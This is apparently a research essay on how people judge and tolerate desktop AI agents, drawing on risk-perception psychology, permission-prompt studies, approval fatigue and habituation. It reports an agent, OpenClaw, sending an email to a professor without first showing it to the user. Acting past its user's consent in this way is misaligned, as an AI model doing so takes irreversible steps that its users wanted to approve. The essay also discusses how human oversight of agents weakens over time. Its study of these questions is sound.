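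Waymo's researchers compared the first 56.7 million miles that its cars drove without a human driver, up to January 2025, with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. They reported 85 per cent fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. That would make the cars more than six times as safe by this measure, above the multiples in the Korean and Chinese surveys. But we can't conclude much about deaths alone from so short a distance, because human drivers would have had fewer than one fatality over it at the national rate of 1.10 per 100 million miles.

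Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, lost its permission to operate after a single accident. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Later that month, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits. The department said the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business the following year.

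Waymo kept its permits and continued to operate in the same city. Officials were evidently judging the company as well as the technology, as the critics who emphasise trust would expect. This suggests that if a maker of desktop agents hid details of an accident, it could damage political tolerance as much as the accident itself did. But this is only one case, and the officials also had a safety reason for their decision.

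### From self-driving cars to desktop agents

Researchers usually compare a self-driving car with a human driver on the same trip. Similarly, a desktop agent can be compared with a person doing the same task. This is a better benchmark than a car because the benefit is similar and the possible mistakes are the same. Suppose people who answer their own messages send 7 in every 10,000 to the wrong contact. If the multiple of 3.5 for property damage also applied to agents, an agent could misdirect at most 2 in 10,000 to be as acceptable as a person.

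The multiple may not carry over to computer agents, since nobody has measured it for misdirected messages or deleted files. The finding that equal safety is not enough is more likely to hold, because it appeared in three countries and with different methods. People will probably also compare agents with themselves, as they do with cars. Users who believe they never send a message to the wrong person will not be impressed that an agent does so less often than the average user.

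Other differences could make people more lenient with agents. In the taxi experiment, fear was the main reason people were less willing to ride in a self-driving car, and a program that looks for a receipt is unlikely to frighten people as much. Users can also start with errands where a mistake hardly matters and check the results, while a passenger has to trust the car with their life on the first trip. But according to Rafe and colleagues, people typically see AI as new and hard to control, and both perceptions could make users stricter.

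Bystanders may react differently to agents than to self-driving cars. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Hulse and colleagues in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed self-driving cars more favourably than regular drivers did. Human drivers already endanger them, so a safer machine would reduce a risk they face every day. But people whose messages are in a friend's mailbox face almost no danger when the friend searches it by hand, so an agent that does the searching adds a risk.

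## Voluntariness and control in people's judgments of agents

When someone gives an agent access to their mailbox, the friends whose messages are in it didn't choose the agent and can't stop it. Psychometric researchers ask about these two things separately, as voluntariness and control. If older hazards are a guide, people who have both a choice and some control should be the most willing to tolerate an agent.

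### Two qualities that usually go together

In Fox-Glassman and Weber's data, the voluntary activities were mostly also the controllable ones, with an absolute correlation of 0.80 between the two traits. Comparing hazards can therefore hardly show whether people tolerate skiing because they choose it or because they can control it.

Voluntariness and control don't always fall under the same factor as dread, however. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026), an article in the Journal of Risk Research, analysed Americans' ratings of the COVID-19 pandemic, the mpox outbreak and the vaccines against each disease. For all four, dread grouped with catastrophic potential and fatal consequences, but for two, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate third factor. Four hazards, all connected with infectious disease, are too few to tell what produces this pattern. If ratings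 of agents show it too, a low dread score won't be enough to predict how people judge them, because someone might have no fear of an agent and still resent having no say over it.

With agents, it is easy to think of people who have only one of the two:

| | Can stop or correct the agent | Cannot stop or correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the agent | A user who approves each action | A user whose agent works overnight |
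| Did not choose it | An employee whose employer requires an agent that asks first | A person whose messages are in the user's mailbox |

The psychometric findings predict the most tolerance in the top left of the table and the least in the bottom right. They don't predict whether the employee or the overnight user will be more tolerant. Starr's 1,000-fold rule can't settle this either, because it doesn't separate control from choice. Nearly all the research on agents concerns people in the top row.

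### Actions that users want to approve

Users seem to object most when an agent does something that reaches another person and can't be taken back. For *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), Pochampally, An and Chen had 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech try OpenClaw for about 45 minutes each. All had used ChatGPT, but none had used OpenClaw. They worked with invented documents and a test email account, and rated the agent from 1 to 5 after each task. The table gives the average ratings.

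| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Recommend one of three internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The researchers designed the last task to have the highest stakes, since a student could lose marks by handing in the wrong file. But the agent only named the file, and the student could check it. OpenClaw sent the email, however, without showing it to the students first, and all 20 complained about that.

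One student admitted telling the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought the agent should have waited for a person to review it. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret": the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without asking. The student had chosen to delegate and lost control only of the final step, which suggests that choosing to use an agent doesn't make up for losing that control.

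The email also had the lowest success rating, so some of the lost trust may reflect a worse result. A worse result is a less convincing explanation for the wish to be asked first, which was at least 1.8 points higher for the email than for any other task. The study can't separate the effect of irreversibility from that of having a recipient, because the email task involved both.

After the session, 18 of the 20 students called OpenClaw riskier than an ordinary chatbot and 14 called it more capable, so at least 12 thought it was both. These students evidently didn't assume, as people often do, that a more useful technology is also safer. Nine would use OpenClaw only for low-risk personal tasks, seven would use it for many everyday tasks, and none ruled out using it. Students who volunteer to try an agent for $20 probably don't include its firmest opponents, but the result shows that people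 can rate an agent as risky and still tolerate it as users.

Apple's research suggests that users also want a say when an agent must choose among several reasonable options. In *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, Cheng, Liang and colleagues ran a "Wizard-of-Oz" study, in which a researcher in another room secretly played the agent. The 20 participants typed requests to book a holiday rental or shop online, watched the supposed agent use the website, and could press a button to interrupt it.

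Participants who knew exactly what they wanted expected the agent to do the task and report back at the end. Those who were still exploring wanted it to stop and ask, since a wrong guess could keep them from learning about other options. One participant didn't mind the agent guessing when the alternatives were similar. A column about the research, *Apple study shows why we want to control AI* (2026), adds that people want a veto over payments, orders and changes to their accounts.

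### Reversibility as a form of control

An approval prompt gives the user control before an action, a stop button during it, and an undo function afterwards. Undo is useful for anyone who doesn't want to watch the agent work. It also makes approval less important, because a user who can restore a deleted file loses little by letting the agent delete it.

Programmers already think about agents in this way. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about the permissions they give to AI agents and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Of those 107, 98.1 per cent were more willing to allow an action that only reads data, 69.2 per cent were less willing to let an agent delete files, and 23.4 per cent said they would never allow it to. One interviewee relied on backups and Git, which stores earlier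 versions of files, so that an agent's mistakes could be undone.

An agent that only reads can still do irreversible harm, because nobody can take back a leaked secret. In the same survey, 58.9 per cent of respondents said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. Many of them would therefore refuse the iPad errand, even though the agent only has to read to find the receipt. But they were answering as users of coding tools, which seldom need access to email, and they might be more flexible about an agent whose job is to handle messages.

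People other than programmers also want to be able to reverse what an agent does. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports a survey of more than 1,000 people in several regions. About eight in ten preferred an agent that asks before taking high-stakes actions, such as handling money, even if that made it slower. They also wanted mistakes to be easy to undo. Among people who use AI every day at work, 94 per cent wanted a person to step in when it makes an error, and about three-quarters considered automatic refunds for its financial mistakes very important.

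Survey respondents don't have to sit through the prompts they ask for, so fewer than eight in ten may put up with them in practice. Refunds wouldn't interrupt the user and would make a financial loss reversible, but they would do little for someone whose agent had sent a private photograph to a colleague.

### Whether the task or the person matters more

If users weigh the risk of each task, they should delegate dangerous ones less often. Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues tested this in *Delegating or Doing?* (2026) with 73 undergraduates, who completed 16 tasks on a website for managing posts and user accounts. One group had only the ordinary menus and forms. Another could also ask a built-in AI assistant to do the work, and a third was told to rely on the assistant as much as possible.

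In the two groups with the assistant, students sent it an average of 0.39 messages per task when they had to delete something and 0.25 when they had to update something. Caution would produce the opposite pattern, though the differences between types of task were not statistically significant (p = 0.086). The differences between students were much larger, and those that lasted across tasks accounted for about half of the variance in use (intraclass correlation = 0.50).

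This seems to contradict the OpenClaw study, where the same students judged the email very differently from the other tasks. But Pochampally's team asked people how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted to be consulted, while Dizon and colleagues counted messages. As Dizon's team acknowledge, someone can let an agent delete something and then check the result carefully. Deleting a record from a website built for an experiment also harms nobody, whereas an email to a professor at least resembles something that could embarrass the sender.

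Together, the two results suggest that a person's general inclination affects whether they use an agent at all, and the type of action affects how much control they want over it. A forecast based only on the risks of each task would miss the effect of general inclination. Trust may be one source of the differences between people, since 57.0 per cent of respondents in Salerno and colleagues' survey were more likely to grant permission when they trusted the tool or its maker. Dizon's team did not measure trust, which is the critics' rival explanation.

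### How people use permission prompts

People can feel they have much more control over an agent than they exercise. A prompt before every action gives the user complete control in principle, but users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

People who approve nearly every request may still be paying attention. If 97 of 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive user would approve 97. To find out whether people notice the dangerous ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it would measure. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and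 about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, its automated check, which blocked 937 of them. The testers caught only six dangerous commands that auto mode missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in this result, because people get more work out of an agent that doesn't keep stopping. The testers' own files also weren't at risk, and they might have read more carefully if they had been. But even if real users were four times as alert, they would still approve nearly half of the dangerous commands.

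Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* attributes the problem to "approval fatigue", meaning that people who click "approve" all day stop paying close attention to what they approve. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 33.6 per cent of programmers said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 20.6 per cent said they approved them by default. Still, 47.7 per cent believed they read the requests carefully. The survey respondents were not Anthropic's testers, but if about half of all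 programmers read prompts carefully, it would be surprising that so few testers noticed a dangerous one.

People keep asking for approval prompts even though they don't use them well. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. A human had explicitly approved most of the agent's oversteps. When participants could set standing rules in advance, they chose "ask" for most of them, which deferred those decisions to prompts that people tend to click through.

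Users do exercise control when an agent gives them something larger to judge. They reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting work. Many of these rejections probably have nothing to do with safety, since a programmer may just prefer another approach. But people are more likely to have an opinion about a plan than about a line of shell code.

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with prompts switched off. This is better evidence of users' tolerance than OpenClaw's default setting, because these users had to turn the prompts off themselves. Some may have been working in an isolated environment where mistakes matter less. They may also still be supervising in other ways, since Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt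 the agent more often.

Other users keep a veto over their agents. *85% Reject an AI Boss* (Meyers, 2026) cites a May 2026 Stack Overflow survey of 1,100 developers and other professionals. In it, 63 per cent rarely or never let agents run entirely on autopilot, and 60 per cent blocked them from making unapproved changes to the system.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans. If the company's figures are right, this makes the agents safer. It may also make users feel less in control, and according to the psychometric account, they would then tolerate the agents less despite the lower danger. Anthropic's experiment can't show whether this happens because it measured only what the testers caught, not how they felt.

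### What people catch when they watch an agent

Watching an agent seems to protect people better than approving its commands one by one, though they enjoy it less. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, studied manipulative web designs, such as boxes that are already ticked and important terms in small print. Their 22 participants did eight web tasks alone. For another eight, they supervised Operator, OpenAI's agent for using websites. Each task contained a different kind of manipulation, and the researchers counted how often people avoided it. These are some of the results:

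| Manipulation | Avoided alone | Avoided while supervising |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful default settings | 33.3% | 80.0% |
| Trick questions | 45.5% | 81.8% |
| Forced disclosure of information | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| Hidden information | 20.0% | 33.3% |
| Forced registration | 40.0% | 25.0% |

Of the 16 kinds of manipulation, supervisors did better on ten and worse on two. On the other four, everyone avoided the trap either way. Each percentage is based on only about 11 people, so the individual figures are rough, but the overall direction is fairly clear.

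People did better when they supervised the agent, though they did not notice more manipulation. They reported seeing nothing manipulative 66 per cent of the time when supervising, compared with 59 per cent when working alone. Tang and colleagues found that people often escaped a trap because they ended the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. Their attention had narrowed to what the agent was clicking, and one participant reported not even seeing the other products on the page.

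The supervisors also felt less in control. The method may partly explain this, since they were watching recordings of Operator and could show disagreement only by pausing or skipping ahead. But they also disliked having the agent choose among several good options without asking, and wanted to make hard-to-reverse financial decisions themselves.

The testers had a veto but rarely used it, while people watching Operator avoided more traps but felt less in control. How much control people feel is therefore a poor measure of how safe they are. It may still be the better predictor of whether users will tolerate an agent, since they can only respond to the control they think they have.

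### Autonomy and the demand for rules

An AI that acts by itself leaves people less control, so they might want stricter rules for it. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which a total of 2,702 participants read descriptions of an AI that was autonomous, able to feel, both or neither. In one example, an autonomous AI called Corion switched itself on when the room got cooler and changed its own goal from doing calculations to reading about the wind.

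In the largest experiment, with 1,451 participants, reading about an autonomous AI made people see AI in general as slightly more harmful. The effect accounted for only about 0.3 per cent of the variance in perceived harm, and about 1 per cent in the previous experiment. Reading about an autonomous AI did not increase support for restrictive AI policies in either experiment.

People who saw more harm in AI tended to support such policies, with correlations of 0.45 and 0.58 in the two experiments. Describing an autonomous AI raised perceived harm slightly but didn't raise support. The effect on perceived harm may have been too small to affect support, or something else, such as a general distrust of technology, may explain both attitudes.

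The experiments are only indirect evidence about desktop agents. The policy questions were about AI in general and included bans on advanced AI developments, which go far beyond requiring an agent to ask before it sends an email. Corion also wasn't working for anybody. A reader might find it odd but harmless, and worry much more about an agent with access to their bank account.

The Collective Intelligence Project's survey suggests that some people want control over agents without wanting stricter regulation. About eight in ten respondents preferred agents that ask before acting in high-stakes settings, while nearly half said AI should face stricter rules than ordinary apps. Some of those who want to be asked may expect companies to provide this without a law.

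### Employees

None of the studies discussed here compares employees who must use an agent with people who chose the same one. Employers are already making this choice for their staff. Garner Health, an American company, used central settings to make auto mode the default in Claude Code for all 550 of its employees. Anthropic presents this as a success, and it may well be one, but the company's decision isn't evidence of what its employees would have chosen.

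Dizon's experiment comes closest to testing the effect of compulsion. Students told to rely on the assistant used it only modestly more than students free to choose, and some of the instructed students hardly used it. So an instruction doesn't easily override people's inclinations. But these students could ignore the instruction without penalty, which an employee often can't, and the researchers didn't ask how risky or acceptable anyone found the assistant.

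Pochampally and colleagues also cite research by Adam and others, which found that people felt more in control and more satisfied when they decided to delegate a task themselves, and could react against the technology when the system initiated the delegation. This supports the prediction about voluntariness, though a system offering to take on a task is different from a manager requiring people to use an agent.

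Surveys of workers mostly cover issues other than being required to use AI. Meyers reports that in a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,397 American adults in March 2026, 80 per cent were unwilling to work under an AI supervisor that assigned their tasks and schedules. Taking orders from software is very different from having to use it. In an August poll by Groundwork Collaborative and Ipsos, about two-thirds of workers expected AI to make work worse, through job losses or more pressure. Someone with that worry might oppose even an agent that never made a mistake, and making the agent easier to stop wouldn't address the worry.

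People may also supervise agents differently at work. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 30.8 per cent said they were more careful with permission requests at work than on personal projects. But one interviewee described reading nothing when a delivery was due in three hours. Even when employees have control over an agent, tight deadlines can leave them no time to use it.

### Bystanders

None of these studies measured what would be tolerated by bystanders, meaning people who receive an agent's messages or whose messages an agent reads. The prediction that bystanders will tolerate less than users therefore rests entirely on research into other hazards.

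The studies of users can't fill this gap. The students who wanted to check the email before it went to a professor were thinking of how it would reflect on them. One said they might have wanted to add or leave out some context. The professor in the scenario might have had other objections, such as having to answer a message that no person had read. Programmers who refuse to let an agent read their email also protect everyone who has written to them, but that protection ends if the programmers change their minds.

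A bystander also has very few of the controls that users ask for. The brother who texted about the iPad never sees a prompt or a stop button, and he can't undo the agent's search of his old messages. If he knows about the agent, he can ask his relative to leave it out of their conversations, which gives him some control if the relative is willing. A stranger whose address is in the same mailbox lacks even that control.

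## Unfamiliarity and the effect of experience

Desktop agents are new, and many of the people who use them or receive their messages don't know what can go wrong. Psychometric researchers measure newness and poor knowledge on separate scales but usually combine them into one factor, unknown risk. There is weaker evidence than one might expect that agents will seem risky at first and that people will tolerate them better with experience.

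### New risks and poorly understood risks

In the 2013 data, newness and poor knowledge had opposite effects on perceived risk. Fox-Glassman and Weber used a regression to estimate the effect of each of the nine scales while holding the other eight constant. An activity's perceived risk rose by 14.4 points for each step towards "new" on the seven-point scale, and fell by 17.3 points for each step towards "not known" to the people exposed. The average activity scored about 35 for risk, and handguns scored highest at 77.

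Suppose people rate a desktop agent one step newer than a web browser, one step less well understood by its users, and the same on every other scale. The regression adds 14.4 points for newness and subtracts 17.3 for poor knowledge, so the agent would seem 2.9 points less risky than the browser. If users came to understand the agent as well as they understand the browser, but it still seemed just as new, it would seem 14.4 points riskier than the browser, so on these figures, teaching people about agents would make agents seem riskier.

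Participants thought that mountain climbers, gun owners, smokers and firefighters knew their risks especially well. Activities like these injure or kill people in obvious ways, so their dangers are easy to know about. Participants thought that people exposed to food colouring knew their risks least, and hardly anyone can point to a victim of it. A new agent might seem safe because its harms are similarly hard to point to, until its failures become well known.

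Fox-Glassman and Weber also ran a simpler analysis with only the two factors. A one-point increase in unknown risk lowered perceived risk by 4.48 points, and a one-point increase in dread raised it by 4.36.

The separate figures for newness and knowledge are not very reliable, however. The regression has nine predictors but only 30 activities, and these two scales are strongly correlated (−0.86) because the older activities are mostly the ones whose dangers people know. The regression can separate the effects of newness and knowledge only by relying on exceptions such as nuclear power, which participants rated the newest of the 30 activities, although they thought people understood the dangers of nine others less well.

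The effect of newness changes direction when the other scales are left out. In the published averages, an activity's age and its perceived risk correlate at about 0.28, so older activities seemed slightly riskier. Leaving out only nuclear power raises the correlation to about 0.48. The regression also implies that more personal control makes an activity seem riskier, by 14.7 points per step, the opposite of what psychometric researchers would expect. In 1978, neither newness nor knowledge among those exposed correlated significantly with perceived risk. These results make it unsafe to assume that people will see agents as risky just because agents are unfamiliar.

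### How Italian workers rated generative AI

*Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence* (Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from a survey of 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology (IT). The workers rated the overall risk of seven digital threats from 1 to 7. They then rated each threat on nine qualities, five of which made up its dread score and four its unknown-risk score. The last two columns show how closely overall risk followed each score.

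| Threat | Overall risk | Dread | Unknown risk | Correlation of risk with dread | Correlation of risk with unknown risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of passwords and other credentials | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 | 0.30 | −0.14 |
| Identity theft | 6.28 | 4.60 | 3.36 | 0.40 | −0.07 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 | 0.32 | −0.17 |
| Phishing | 6.14 | 4.25 | 2.69 | 0.44 | −0.10 |
| Sharing information on social media | 5.35 | 4.26 | 3.56 | 0.26 | −0.04 |
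| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 | 0.47 | −0.05 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 | 0.42 | 0.12 |

Generative AI had by far the highest score for unknown risk but the second-lowest for overall risk, above only internet browsing. Dread accounted for about 22 per cent of the differences in how risky workers thought generative AI was, while unknown risk accounted for less than 1 per cent. These figures come from correlations across individual workers' ratings of the same threat, so they avoid the averaging problem in the classic studies.

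Generative AI looks safe next to malware, phishing and theft because those threats are harmful by definition, while generative AI is a useful tool that sometimes causes harm. Browsing is a fairer comparison because it is also useful. The workers considered generative AI riskier, more dreadful and much less well known than browsing, as a psychometric researcher would predict. The individual correlations suggest that dread explains more of the difference in perceived risk than unfamiliarity does.

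The study also covered generative AI rather than agents. Its questionnaire defined generative AI as software that creates text, images or video, and gave ChatGPT as one of the examples. A desktop agent can also leak its user's passwords. Workers who thought of an agent as another chatbot might give it a risk score near 4, while those who thought of it as a new way to lose their passwords might give it more than 6.

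People who knew more about computers were more confident about their own safety. The workers compared their risk of a cyberattack with that of people of the same age and IT expertise, on a scale from −2 (much less at risk) to 2 (much more). IT workers averaged −1.12 and the others −0.56. IT workers did report taking more precautions, but a whole group can hardly be that much safer than people of the same age and expertise. Carbone and colleagues suggest that such confidence can turn into complacency over time, but they questioned each worker only once, so they couldn't observe a change.

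### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude work without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent among users who had reached 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with around ten sessions. (A turn is the work Claude does before it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user.) Anthropic concludes that people go from approving each action to watching the agent and stepping in when necessary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly interprets the figures as a change in the form of oversight rather than its disappearance.

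This is plausible, since a user who can refuse an action at a prompt has less need to interrupt. But many interruptions have little to do with safety. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that in 32 per cent of cases users interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction, and in 17 per cent because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some users interrupted because they had all the help they needed. Interruptions show that experienced users are still paying some attention, but not that they would notice a leaked password.

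Part of the increase in automatic approval may also come from users discovering the setting. Claude Code asked for manual approval by default when Anthropic collected these data, so a newcomer who approved every action may not have known that automatic approval was available. Newer data will be harder to interpret, because Anthropic made automatic review the default for individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. Since then, users have been able to stop seeing most prompts without gaining experience or choosing to.

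### Learning, habituation or self-selection

Experienced users may be more tolerant because they have learned that the agent usually does good work, or because they have become habituated and react less to each prompt after seeing so many. The cautious users may also have left. Newcomers will probably become more tolerant too if the cause is learning from good results. But if the bold users are the ones who stay, their behaviour is weak evidence of how the rest of the public would react.

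Self-selection alone could produce the whole increase. Suppose 1,000 people start using an agent, and 200 of them let it work without approval from the first day while 800 never do. If 500 of the 800 stop using it and all of the 200 stay, the share of users who let the agent work without approval doubles from 20 to 40 per cent, although nobody who stayed has changed their behaviour.

These numbers are invented, but some users do have more reason to leave than others. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. When a session ran into trouble, people who seemed to be novices at the task gave up without producing any code 19 per cent of the time, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else. Someone who abandons one session may keep using the product, and a novice at one task may be experienced with Claude Code. But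 people who keep failing are presumably less likely to reach their 750th session.

The best way to rule out self-selection is to follow the same people over time. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) did this with 400 programmers who repeatedly reviewed code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. Between the first and last tenths of each programmer's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9 to 42.4 per cent, and the number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22 per cent. In the same projects, the approval rate for code written by people fell during the first half of 2025, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

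Yu and colleagues think habituation is the most likely explanation, because the reviewers whose approval rates rose also tended to write fewer comments. But improvements in the agents' code would have the same effect, since reviewers would find fewer faults. The agents received updates during the study, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not measure code quality directly. Approval did follow each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date, which is a good argument against improvement as the full explanation. However, experience and date are hard to separate because reviewers gain experience as the months pass.

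Anthropic's experiment with paid testers is stronger evidence of habituation, because the testers refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. Even if the agent's work improved, that wouldn't justify the decline, because a dangerous command is just as dangerous late in a session. The testers may have learned from dozens of harmless prompts that they could ignore prompts, so habituation can itself involve learning the wrong lesson. The experiment covered only single sessions, so it can't show what happens over months.

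There is also evidence that people give agents more freedom because the agents fail less often, which is a sensible reason to check less. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while their average interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. In the 400,000 sessions, the agent took about 12 actions per instruction from an expert and five per instruction from a novice. Experts' sessions were also about twice as likely to end in verified success, such as code that passed its tests.

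People can learn only from the failures they notice, though. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed 12 regular AI users. One described checking the work at first and then stopping: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Another started checking again after an AI cited an article that didn't exist. The researchers then had 36 people do programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made hidden errors and sometimes errors that caused visible failures. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden errors while feeling confident.

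Experience can therefore make people too optimistic even if they learn sensibly from what they see. If an agent makes ten mistakes in 100 jobs, five obvious and five hidden, a user who notices all the obvious ones and one hidden one will put the error rate at 6 per cent. Another 1,000 jobs won't correct the estimate. An obvious failure, such as a deleted inbox, might make the user more careful, but Dissanayake and colleagues could not tell from their interviews whether such caution lasts.

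Learning, habituation and self-selection probably all contribute, but we can't tell from the usage data how much each one does. The evidence for habituation is strongest for permission prompts, where a user makes the same small decision repeatedly. Salerno and colleagues recommend that software not treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue. The same caution applies to using approval rates to predict tolerance. A user who has clicked "approve" 500 times may be willing to let the agent act alone, or may be tired of being asked and shocked by what the agent does next.

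### Confidence and knowledge

People who use AI often feel that they understand it, but they know little more about it than others do. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 American adults in the summer of 2026, in which respondents judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate.

| | All adults | Daily users of AI |
|---|---|---|
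| Say they understand the basics of how AI works | 59% | 82% |
| Average share of statements judged correctly | 48% | 49% |
| Are worried about AI | 50% | 48% |

The column for all adults includes the daily users, who made up 27 per cent of them. Without them, about 50 per cent of adults said they understood the basics. Daily users were about 32 percentage points more likely to claim understanding, but scored only one or two points higher on the test.

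Katherine Ognyanova, who co-wrote the survey report, concluded that use seems to increase confidence much faster than it increases knowledge. The survey can't prove that use caused the confidence, since people who already felt confident may have been quicker to take up AI. The statements may also have tested facts that daily use doesn't teach. A person can learn which errands an agent handles badly without learning how a language model works. But that practical knowledge wouldn't protect users from prompt injection, which they have to understand before they can look out for it.

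Daily users were almost as worried about AI as everyone else. Between late 2024 and the summer of 2026, the share of adults who had used a major AI tool rose from 50 to 72 per cent, while the share who said they were angry about AI rose from 19 to 30 per cent. In 2026, 59 per cent wanted strict regulation. The survey was about AI in general, and the researchers recruited respondents from online panels instead of drawing a random sample. Still, it gives no sign that wider use has made Americans more politically tolerant of AI.

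### Nuclear power after 35 years

People can become more familiar with a technology and still dread it, as the ratings of nuclear power show. In 1978, nuclear power stood out from the other activities on both dread and unknown risk. By 2013 it ranked only tenth of 30 on unknown risk, but it still had the highest dread rating and the second-highest perceived risk. Participants also wanted it to be about two and a half times safer, although the 2013 figures for desired safety are questionable.

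Nuclear power's score on unknown risk would have fallen somewhat even if nobody had changed their mind about it, because the factor itself changed. In 1978, dread, catastrophic potential and lack of control all raised an activity's score, and nuclear power was high on all three. In 2013, dread and catastrophic potential hardly affected the score, and a high chance of death lowered it. But in the 2013 ratings themselves, people thought the dangers of nuclear power were better understood than those of food colouring, and they dreaded nuclear power far more.

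An old activity can also become less familiar. High-school and college football scored higher on both factors in 2013 than in 1978. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that people had learned from news about concussions how little anyone knew about the long-term effects of head injuries, though they didn't test this. The same could happen to agents if longtime users found out that their private messages had been leaking all along.

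The comparison with nuclear power fits bystanders better than it fits people who use agents. Most people have lived with nuclear power for decades without ever operating a reactor, so their familiarity comes from the news rather than their own experience. Someone who runs an agent every day sees hundreds of tasks go well, but a friend whose messages are in that user's mailbox sees none of them and may hear about agents mainly when one has done something wrong.

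## Catastrophic potential and the reaction to single incidents

People who never use an agent still hear about its worst failures, and one such story may shape their opinion more than a year of successful errands. Psychometric researchers have two reasons to expect this. People worry more about hazards that can harm many people at once, which is called catastrophic potential. They may also treat a small accident as a signal event, a warning of worse to come, and react far more strongly than the damage alone would explain.

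### Many victims at once

Risk analysts usually multiply the probability of an accident by the harm it would do. By this measure, one accident a century that kills 1,000 people is no worse than ten separate deaths a year. People have some good reason to consider the single accident worse, because hospitals, insurers and neighbours can cope with ten deaths a year, but a thousand on one day may overwhelm them all.

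Desktop agents rarely put lives at risk, so their closest equivalent to a catastrophe is one flaw or bad update that harms many users at once. Such an update can reach every user within hours, though central control can also limit the damage. Cowork's tasks run on Anthropic's servers, so the company could presumably stop them all at the same time. Nobody could do that for copies of OpenClaw on users' own machines.

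Suppose two agents have a million users each. Each user of agent A has an independent 1 per cent chance each year of losing $500 through one of the agent's mistakes. Agent B doesn't make such mistakes, but each year there is a 1 per cent chance that a bad update costs every user $500.

| | Agent A: separate mistakes | Agent B: one shared failure |
|---|---|---|
| One user's chance of losing $500 in a year | 1% | 1% |
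| Expected loss per user per year | $5 | $5 |
| Expected total loss per year | $5 million | $5 million |
| Victims in a typical year | About 10,000 | None |
| Victims in a very bad year | Slightly more than 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Chance of ten years without a victim | Practically zero | About 90% |

The two agents are equally risky to a user who thinks only of their own money. The difference matters to a bank that must refund the losses, because it can budget for $5 million a year but may not survive a $500 million bill. It also matters to a government that would face a million angry people. Catastrophic potential should therefore affect political tolerance more than it affects use.

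People also learn much less about agent B from experience. With agent A, a million users provide a million separate trials every year, so its error rate soon becomes obvious. Agent B's users together provide only one trial a year, because either everyone loses money or nobody does. Ten years without a failure would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the yearly chance of failure is below about 26 per cent.

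Some analysts have tried to include the extra concern in the calculation by counting an accident with N victims as N^a, where a is greater than 1. If a is 1.2, agent A's 10,000 separate losses still count as 10,000, because 1 to any power is 1. Agent B's expected score is 0.01 × 1,000,000^1.2, or about 158,000, which is about 16 times agent A's. If a is 1.5, agent B's score is 1,000 times agent A's.

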